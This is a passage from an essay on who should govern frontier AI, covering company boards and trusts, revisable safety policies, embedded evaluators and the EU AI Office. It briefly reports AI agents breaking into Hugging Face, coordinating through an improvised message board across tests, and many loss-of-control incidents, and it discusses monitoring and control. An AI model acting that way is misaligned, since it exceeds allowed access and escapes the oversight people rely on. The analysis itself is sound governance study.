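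Their diagnosis combines the right to decide with the ability to carry out a decision. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it lacked people willing to go along with the dismissal, and that willingness is closer to perceived legitimacy. Most employees threatened to resign, and OpenAI could not have done much without them. The board might have lost even if it had explained itself perfectly. With loyal staff it might have won, but it would have had no better claim to speak for humanity.

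Giving reasons is also a weak form of accountability if the people who hear them can't do anything about a bad answer. Landemore and Tasioulas want citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account, which would at least involve people from outside the companies. Otherwise, a board could satisfy its employees, whose income depends on the company, by explaining itself fully to them, without answering to anyone else.

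### The case for leaving decisions to companies

Defenders of the companies argue that companies would decide better than anyone else, or that the alternatives are more dangerous. Few say that companies have a right to rule. In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung argued that AI companies should take the lead in the early stages of governing AI. She accepted that people see states as the only legitimate political authorities, that only states can pass laws, and that their purpose includes providing public goods. But she argued that laws are written as if technology didn't change, that few officials understand it, and that its effects cross borders. She said a government that can't follow the technology either clamps down out of fear or does too little too late. Companies, in her view, employ the experts, see new developments first and already work across many countries.

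Leung assumed that companies pursue profit, and argued that this can still lead them to behave well because costly regulation, angry customers and departing staff all threaten profit. In one of her examples, most American companies that make DNA to order were already screening their customers for malicious intentions a couple of years before this became government policy. She added that a company planning for the long term needs working markets and a stable society, so it has its own reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

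This argument supports companies taking the lead, but not deciding alone. Leung said that companies were not sufficient, that independent organisations were often better at monitoring compliance, and that the public should be able to hold the whole system to account. When an audience member asked about differences between companies, she conceded that some don't care about safety and ethics and get away with it. Her concession weakens the argument more for AI than for most industries, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Voluntary DNA screening has the same weakness, since a would-be poisoner needs only one company that doesn't screen.

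Eight years later, companies still know much more than governments about their own models, but even they can be surprised. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would break into Hugging Face. Knowing a model well also doesn't tell anyone how much danger the public should accept. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts how Britain settled a comparable question about human embryos by law, licensing the research and banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament could set that limit without knowing how to run the experiments. *Silicon Sovereigns* cautions that limits were easier to agree on in this case because fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose.

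Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a more precise argument from expertise. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in saying that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could take up nearly all the effort and still miss some of the biggest risks. For this reason, in 2023 and 2024 he preferred rules that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. By 2026 he thought the dangers were specific enough for a government to test frontier models and block unsafe ones, as it does with aircraft. If he is right, the argument that regulators know too little gets weaker as the risks become clearer.

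In an emergency, a company can withdraw a dangerous model the same afternoon, something a legislature can't do. This is a good reason to let companies withdraw models without asking permission, but releasing a dangerous model is seldom as urgent. Landemore and Tasioulas also warn that concentrated power, though fast, is more likely to produce foolish decisions.

The most direct defences of the companies' freedom in 2026 came from opinion writers. Blaze Media accepts that AI poses real risks but argues that governments shouldn't dictate how fast Americans can build it, and that an international scheme could bring in limits on speech that the US Constitution forbids. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a joint slowdown would mainly benefit Anthropic and other large companies, because newcomers couldn't afford to comply with the rules. Compliance does cost small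 companies more relative to their size, but lawmakers can allow for this, as California did when it reserved the heavier duties in SB 53 for developers with large revenues.

Competition limits what any single company can get away with, and a world with five frontier developers is safer from domination than a world with one. But companies compete to please their customers, and if customers don't notice a danger to strangers, the company that spends least on preventing it can charge the lowest price.

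Property and freedom of enterprise have value beyond the results they produce. People who have built something normally have a claim to decide what happens to it, without having to prove that society will benefit. But that claim doesn't extend to endangering the neighbours, so the owner of a fireworks factory can choose the colours of her fireworks but can't store gunpowder next to a school.

The best reason to leave companies some power is that a state controlling advanced AI by itself would be dangerous. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei worried that automated weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A government that needs thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd will fail if enough of them refuse. With automated drones, it would need only a handful of people. A company that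 can refuse to supply the drones is one more obstacle to tyranny, and may be an important one if courts and legislators react slowly.

But the danger of concentrated power is an equally good reason not to let a company decide alone. In his June essay Amodei concludes that advanced AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Someone who fears the state has good reason to want independent companies that can refuse its demands, but it doesn't follow that those companies may expose the public to whatever dangers they think worthwhile.

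### What leaders say about their own right to decide

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people and companies making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation.

Amodei develops the point in his 2026 essays. In January he doubted whether political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring, as Axios reported. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said that society must have a say in how people use the technology. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He now wants a public authority that can halt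 a model's training as well as its release, according to a Japanese report on the essay, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Other leaders have said less about their own position. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Neither reply addressed who had the right to set the pace. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, has been blunter, writing that AI is anti-democratic because it requires so much capital, according to Obsolete.

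Amodei becomes less definite when interviewers ask about giving up control. In a September 2026 CBS interview quoted in Obsolete, Jo Ling Kent asked whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He then said he didn't know about handing it over, but that democratic governments might oversee it jointly, which would take years to arrange. In a podcast that February, he had suggested that representative governments might contribute to the rules for Claude's conduct, though not yet, because legislation is slow. Obsolete points out that he also expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027. Joint control could therefore come too late for the decisions it was meant to cover. The American legislation he proposed in November could take effect sooner.

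Everyone already knew that nobody had elected Amodei, so his saying it on television adds no evidence for the third premise, though it does make a later claim to a mandate awkward for Anthropic. An admission is better evidence when the speaker knows something others don't and would face consequences for saying something false. Anthropic's warnings to investors meet both conditions better than an interview does, because its managers know how commercial pressure affects their decisions and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. But companies tend to warn investors of every risk their lawyers can identify, so a warning is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

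Candour can be good for business. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay also reads as a positioning statement, and The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation. Actions that cost a company money are harder to dismiss as self-serving. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to make the model more secure and more likely to behave as intended. It is unclear how much the delay cost. The company's shares rose by 5% on the day of the announcement, though newly listed shares can move for many reasons.

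A technology leader who says that nobody should have his power, but keeps using it, may be a hypocrite, or he may honestly believe that somebody worse would decide if he stepped aside. His argument could be right even if he is insincere. We would learn more about his sincerity from whether he obeyed a public authority that blocked a model he was sure was safe.

### The Vatican's position

Pope Leo XIV reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. On 25 May 2026 the Vatican presented *Magnifica humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, his first encyclical, which is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it calls for guardrails to make AI reduce inequality and poverty instead of worsening them, to improve conditions for workers, and to limit technology companies' power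 over the vast computing resources behind AI.

The consent argument starts from the right to impose risk, so a company could satisfy it by making only safe models. The pope might still fault that company if nearly all the benefits went to people who were already rich, because the encyclical starts from human dignity.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the presentation that some people might mistakenly think computer scientists like him handle matters of AI best. In Stuff, the McGill researchers read this as an admission that companies can't govern themselves. But the words they quote are about expertise, which a company could broaden by hiring philosophers and priests without giving anyone outside the company power over it.

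The pope, whom only cardinals elected, also lacks a mandate from the public, but he isn't claiming the power to release an AI model. He needs good reasons for what he says, and his listeners are free to ignore them.

### A careful company and a reckless government

Public control is easiest to defend when the public authority is more careful than the company. In September 2026, the US government looked less careful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It describes a fearful industry facing fearless governments.

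Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help an amateur design a pandemic virus. The company wants to wait a year before releasing it. An elected government thinks the tests overstate the risk and wants the model on sale before the next election.

If the government permits the release but doesn't require it, the company can wait, because a company needs no special right to refrain from endangering people.

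If the government orders the release, the company still has a strong case for refusing. The second premise applies to governments too, and the virus would threaten people abroad who had no vote. But the company should refuse openly and let a court decide whether the order is lawful. If it secretly weakened the model before handing it over, neither voters nor judges could correct a mistake. Refusing would also be harder to justify if the country needed the model for its defence, which was part of the Defense Department's complaint about Anthropic.

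Suppose instead that the government bans the release and the company is sure that the model is safe and would save lives. The company should obey, even if it is right. It can argue in public, go to court and campaign for a different government. Releasing the model would impose a risk, and judging the size of a risk correctly doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. People who could have benefited may die in the meantime, which is a serious drawback of the consent argument and a good reason for public authorities to decide quickly.

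The hardest case is a company that thinks a reckless government is about to build something catastrophic, and that it can prevent this only by breaking the law to build a more powerful system itself. If the company is right, going ahead would make people safer, so someone who judges authority by its results, as Raz does, might support it. But each company would have to judge for itself whether this exception applied, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. Among several companies, one could easily conclude by mistake that it was the careful one.

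A company that obeys the law could still let a disaster happen that it might have prevented, and an election afterwards would come too late. People accept a similar risk when they put elected politicians in charge of the army, because a president with poor judgment may lose a war while a general who knows better has to stand by.

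## Boards, trusts and promises as checks on AI companies

When critics ask AI companies who elected them, some point to a person or group with the power to stop them. Giving someone that power is a form of self-binding, which means limiting your own future choices because you expect to be tempted. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The plan works because the crew have wax in their ears and can't be tempted by the song.

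When a company lets a board or a trust overrule its managers, it asks the public to rely on that arrangement instead of on the chief executive's character. The arrangement might prevent some bad decisions, but it doesn't give the company public authority, since nobody elected the overseers either.

### Four questions about a check

Whether a company has really bound itself depends on four things:

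1. Who can intervene, and can they stop a decision or only comment on it?
2. What can they see without depending on the managers they oversee?
3. Can those managers, or their allies, remove them?
4. Have they ever used their power, and did their decision last?

Overseers can stop a dangerous decision only if they notice it, object to it and get their way, so a weakness at any one step limits the whole arrangement. If they notice half of all dangerous decisions, object to half of those and win 80% of the disputes, they stop 20% of the dangerous decisions (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). Winning every dispute would raise this to only 25%, while noticing every dangerous decision would raise it to 40%. Companies tend to advertise their overseers' legal powers, but giving overseers better information may do more good.

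The answer to the fourth question is the hardest to interpret, because overseers who have never intervened may be powerless, or managers may behave well because they know the overseers could step in.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In June 2023 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Sam Altman why people should trust him. He replied that they shouldn't trust any one person with this technology. He added that he had no special voting shares and that the board could fire him.

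OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and four years later created a for-profit subsidiary, which it said the nonprofit would govern, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Investors couldn't remove the nonprofit's directors, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, held only one of the six board seats. On 17 November 2023, four of the other directors dismissed him as chief executive.

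Altman returned within days of being fired, after most of the staff threatened to resign. Their threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman then left the board.

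The board had some real power, since Altman made concessions to get his job back. He stayed off the board at first and accepted an inquiry, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out for the new directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board that month.

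WilmerHale's summary confirms that the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it gives outsiders little help in judging whether they should have. The directors who received the full report had gained their seats through the settlement that reinstated him.

### The restructuring of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed this only after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers from two advocacy groups, reviews each concession. The lawyers aren't neutral, since they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, but they mark several of the concessions as fulfilled.

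When the new company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions, including a halt to a model's release.

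The committee has strong powers to intervene, but its independence is more doubtful. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, while all the other directors sit on both boards and therefore oversee themselves. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but hadn't done so by September. The two directors it appointed in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

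The committee may not see much of what the company does either. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". That was an odd description of a nonprofit that can halt a release, though he may have answered that way because a lawyer had asked him about research staff.

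The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it more urgent to know what the committee can see. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that AI agents from separate tests were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on dangerous abilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them. The committee oversees those decisions, which is difficult if it learns of a problem only after the leaders have dealt with it.

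The committee has at least used its power. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This is a better record than the 2023 board's, because the committee's decisions held. But OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than a three-month delay that let a competitor get ahead.

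### Overseers whom the company can't remove

The attorneys general are more independent than any committee, since OpenAI can't dismiss them. The restructuring terms entitle them to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and they can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They also get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

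On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance rules. Bonta could have brought such claims against a business that had never promised him anything. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that he was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

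According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, an official with a subpoena learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed to the public.

Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a tiny sum for OpenAI. They could be much larger if the judge counted every misled customer separately. The court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

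### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, tried to enforce its founding promises in court. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of having "stole[n] a charity". According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

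On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

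The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at its expense. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury didn't decide that either. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate appeal to the same court by his company xAI, in a trade secrets case.

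Time limits on lawsuits can make it hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. A donor may think each step too small to justify suing, and by the time the overall change is obvious, it may be too late to sue over the first steps. Musk argued that he hadn't grasped the full change until 2023, but the jury found that he had known enough by 2021.

Musk was also a poor stand-in for the public, because he owned a rival company and, according to OpenAI's lawyers, had once tried to take control of OpenAI's for-profit arm. But his lawsuit produced useful evidence, including Kolter's account of the two delays, which he gave in testimony at the trial.

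### Anthropic's trust and Meta's founder

Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it made public in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company themselves and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority.

The trustees can't stop a model themselves, only choose directors who might, and they depend on those directors to learn of a danger in time. Anthropic's managers can't dismiss the trustees, but under the 2023 design a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust's future partly depends on investors who may care mainly about profit.

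The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Overruling a chief executive is much harder than appointing a director, and no public dispute has shown whether directors chosen by the trust could do so. They might face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board if they dismissed a popular leader.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and the company doesn't claim to have limited his power. His shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. The board can advise him, but it can't stop him for long. The usual argument for this arrangement is that a founder with secure control can give up short-term profit without fearing his shareholders. He could use that freedom to delay a dangerous model, but the decision would be entirely his. Meta's critics at least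 know who has the power, whereas OpenAI's supporters in 2023 may have overestimated the power of its board.

### Policies that a company can rewrite

AI companies also bind themselves with written policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other developers soon wrote similar policies.

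Anthropic has changed some of these promises. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safety measures before any of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having done everything it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It also said its current policy described the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised. The change to the promise appeared only in a marked-up copy of the policy, not in the main list of revisions.

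Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It had no such lead that month by Epoch AI's measure of general ability, so the new policy wouldn't have required a pause.

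The change has a reasonable defence. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace, and it is more honest for a company to withdraw a promise it knows it wouldn't keep. Outsiders can also see more than before, because the new policy commits Anthropic to publishing reports on the risks of its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. But a pledge that lapses when rivals are close protects the public least when a company is under most pressure to hurry.

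OpenAI has two safety policies, and it can be fined for breaking only the weaker one. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, applies mainly to models the company has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. Not For Private Gain adds that the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer one OpenAI "may" ask for outside input. Fining companies for breaking their own policies also gives them a reason to make those policies less demanding.

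### The pledges of September 2026

Employees joined the argument over the pace of AI development in 2026 with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They know more about their company than most outsiders do, but they can't stop development with a letter, and their employer can dismiss the people who sign it. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced a decision when nearly all of them threatened to leave, but they did so to reinstate their chief executive rather than to restrain him.

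Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could admit them on its own, and promised to. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

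Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they do other significant business.

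The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, and Anthropic said the claim didn't accurately describe all its discussions.

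By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements with evaluators. The table combines information from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's terms as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

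| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty | Models and their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
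| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | The largest training run of its kind at OpenAI, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
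| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic had come closer to keeping its promise. METR has access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access", which seems a fair description of METR's access but not of SecureBio's.

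The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November offered less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

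Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

Employees may be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. The public can't tell which account is right, but fear could keep staff quiet either way.

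Most of the evidence about how well the pledges work is still to come. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027, and nobody will know how much the companies redact until the evaluators publish reports with unfavorable findings.

Evaluators such as METR have skilled staff but can't stop a release, even with perfect access. They can only publish what they find, and the companies choose them and can decline to renew their agreements. They would be more useful if they reported directly to someone with the power to act, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but apparently has no staff of its own.

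### Whether revisable promises have any force

Some critics think a promise a company can rewrite is worth nothing. They have a good argument, because companies have tended to loosen their promises when keeping them became difficult. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while its rivals were level with it. OpenAI had said it would update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model became critically dangerous, but it gave its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity without updating the framework first.

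Others point out that companies slowed down in 2026 even though no law required it. When Astra approached the critical level, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and further steps to slow training. The company had set that level in April 2025, long before it knew which model would reach it, so the pause is some evidence that a written rule can influence a decision.

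The pause isn't strong evidence that a promise can constrain an AI company, though. OpenAI had just learned that its agents had broken into another company, and almost any business might pause after that, with or without a policy. It also restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had updated the framework. A pause would be better evidence if it lasted until the company had met conditions set in advance.

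Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is even weaker evidence that promises restrain AI companies, since it came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause. Its leaders apparently chose to wait because they thought it wise. That may be to their credit, but it leaves the public depending on their judgement, which is what self-binding is meant to avoid.

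Promises can still help outsiders hold companies to account. Because Altman had promised "employee-like access", Korbak could call the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Without it, people might have seen the company's four assessors simply as a generous step. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the assessors well chosen, but he could also show exactly where it fell short of the promise. Breaking a promise in public does some damage to a company's reputation, at least among people who follow the subject. The damage may be small among the general public, many of whom have no opinion of these companies.

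A company could make its promises harder to change. OpenAI already has to warn the attorneys general three weeks before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission, but the restructuring terms don't require notice of changes to its *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI announced any weakening of that policy three weeks in advance, evaluators and officials could object before it took effect.

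## Governments, international bodies, experts and citizens as alternatives

Boards and outside evaluators leave the final decision about an AI model with the company. Governments, international bodies, independent experts or ordinary citizens could make some of these decisions instead, and the same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Did the people affected authorise it to decide?
2. Can anyone hold it to account?
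3. Does it know enough?
4. Can it act in time?

The table gives short answers, with a frontier developer for comparison.

| Who decides | Authorised? | Accountable? | Knows enough? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No | To shareholders, and to courts after harm | Knows most about its own models | Within hours |
| National regulator | At home, but not abroad | To legislators and courts | Depends on what it can get from companies | In weeks or years |
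| State-run AI project | At home, but not abroad | Hardly, if it works in secret | Yes, if it can hire the staff | Within hours |
| International body | By governments, not directly by citizens | To its member states | Depends on inspections | Slowly, especially if members have vetoes |
| Independent experts | Only if a public body appoints them | To whoever appoints and pays them | About tests, but not about which risks people accept | In days or months, if they have access |
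| Citizens' assembly | Partly, since anyone could be selected | Hardly, since nobody can vote its members out | Only after experts have taught them | In months |

No group does well on all four questions. The people who build the models know the most and can act the fastest, while those with a better claim to authority depend on them for information.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

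A government can regulate AI companies or build AI itself. The European Union regulates them through its 2024 AI Act. Although the EU is a union of 27 countries, its executive, the European Commission, works much as a national regulator would under the act. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

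Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. If the office thinks a developer is falling short, it can increase the pressure step by step:

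1. It discusses the problem with the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such talks as a "first tool of choice".
2. It demands documents and other information, under Article 91 of the Act.
3. It tests the model, or appoints independent experts to do so, and can ask for the source code (Article 92).
4. It requires the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market (Article 93).

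The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. This could fix the main weakness of voluntary safety policies, which is that developers are free to drop them, as Anthropic was with its pledge to pause.

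The AI Office began demanding information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office also wanted to know how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

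On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, even an honest company can't tell a regulator everything it needs to know, and the regulator has to run its own tests.

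The EU's AI Office needs both staff and access to models to test them. It has about 125 staff, and it waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. More staff would not prevent delays like the one with Mythos, because another government's export rules can hold up access that European law guarantees.

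The Act may also not cover testing, the stage at which the break-ins happened. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption covers testing, and four members of the European Parliament have warned of the same gap. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can examine a model once it is on sale but can't punish a developer whose agents escape before then.

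The elected European Parliament and national governments approved the EU's AI Act, so the Commission has a better claim than any company to set limits for Europe. It also answers to the Parliament, and companies can challenge its fines in court. But it has little power over a model that a laboratory in California never releases, and withdrawing a model from the European market achieves little if people have already downloaded its weights.

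### A state that builds its own AI

Publicly owned AI can compete with private companies or replace them. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* argues for competition. The US government would fund general models and offer them to everyone, as it provides roads and a postal service. Private companies would then have to match the public models' price and ethical standards. A public agency would decide how to train the models, so citizens could influence choices such as whether to use copyrighted books.

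Such a public option would give people an alternative to private chatbots, but it wouldn't stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. A state could try to prevent that by bringing all frontier development into a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but its aim was to develop artificial general intelligence before China did, rather than to slow development.

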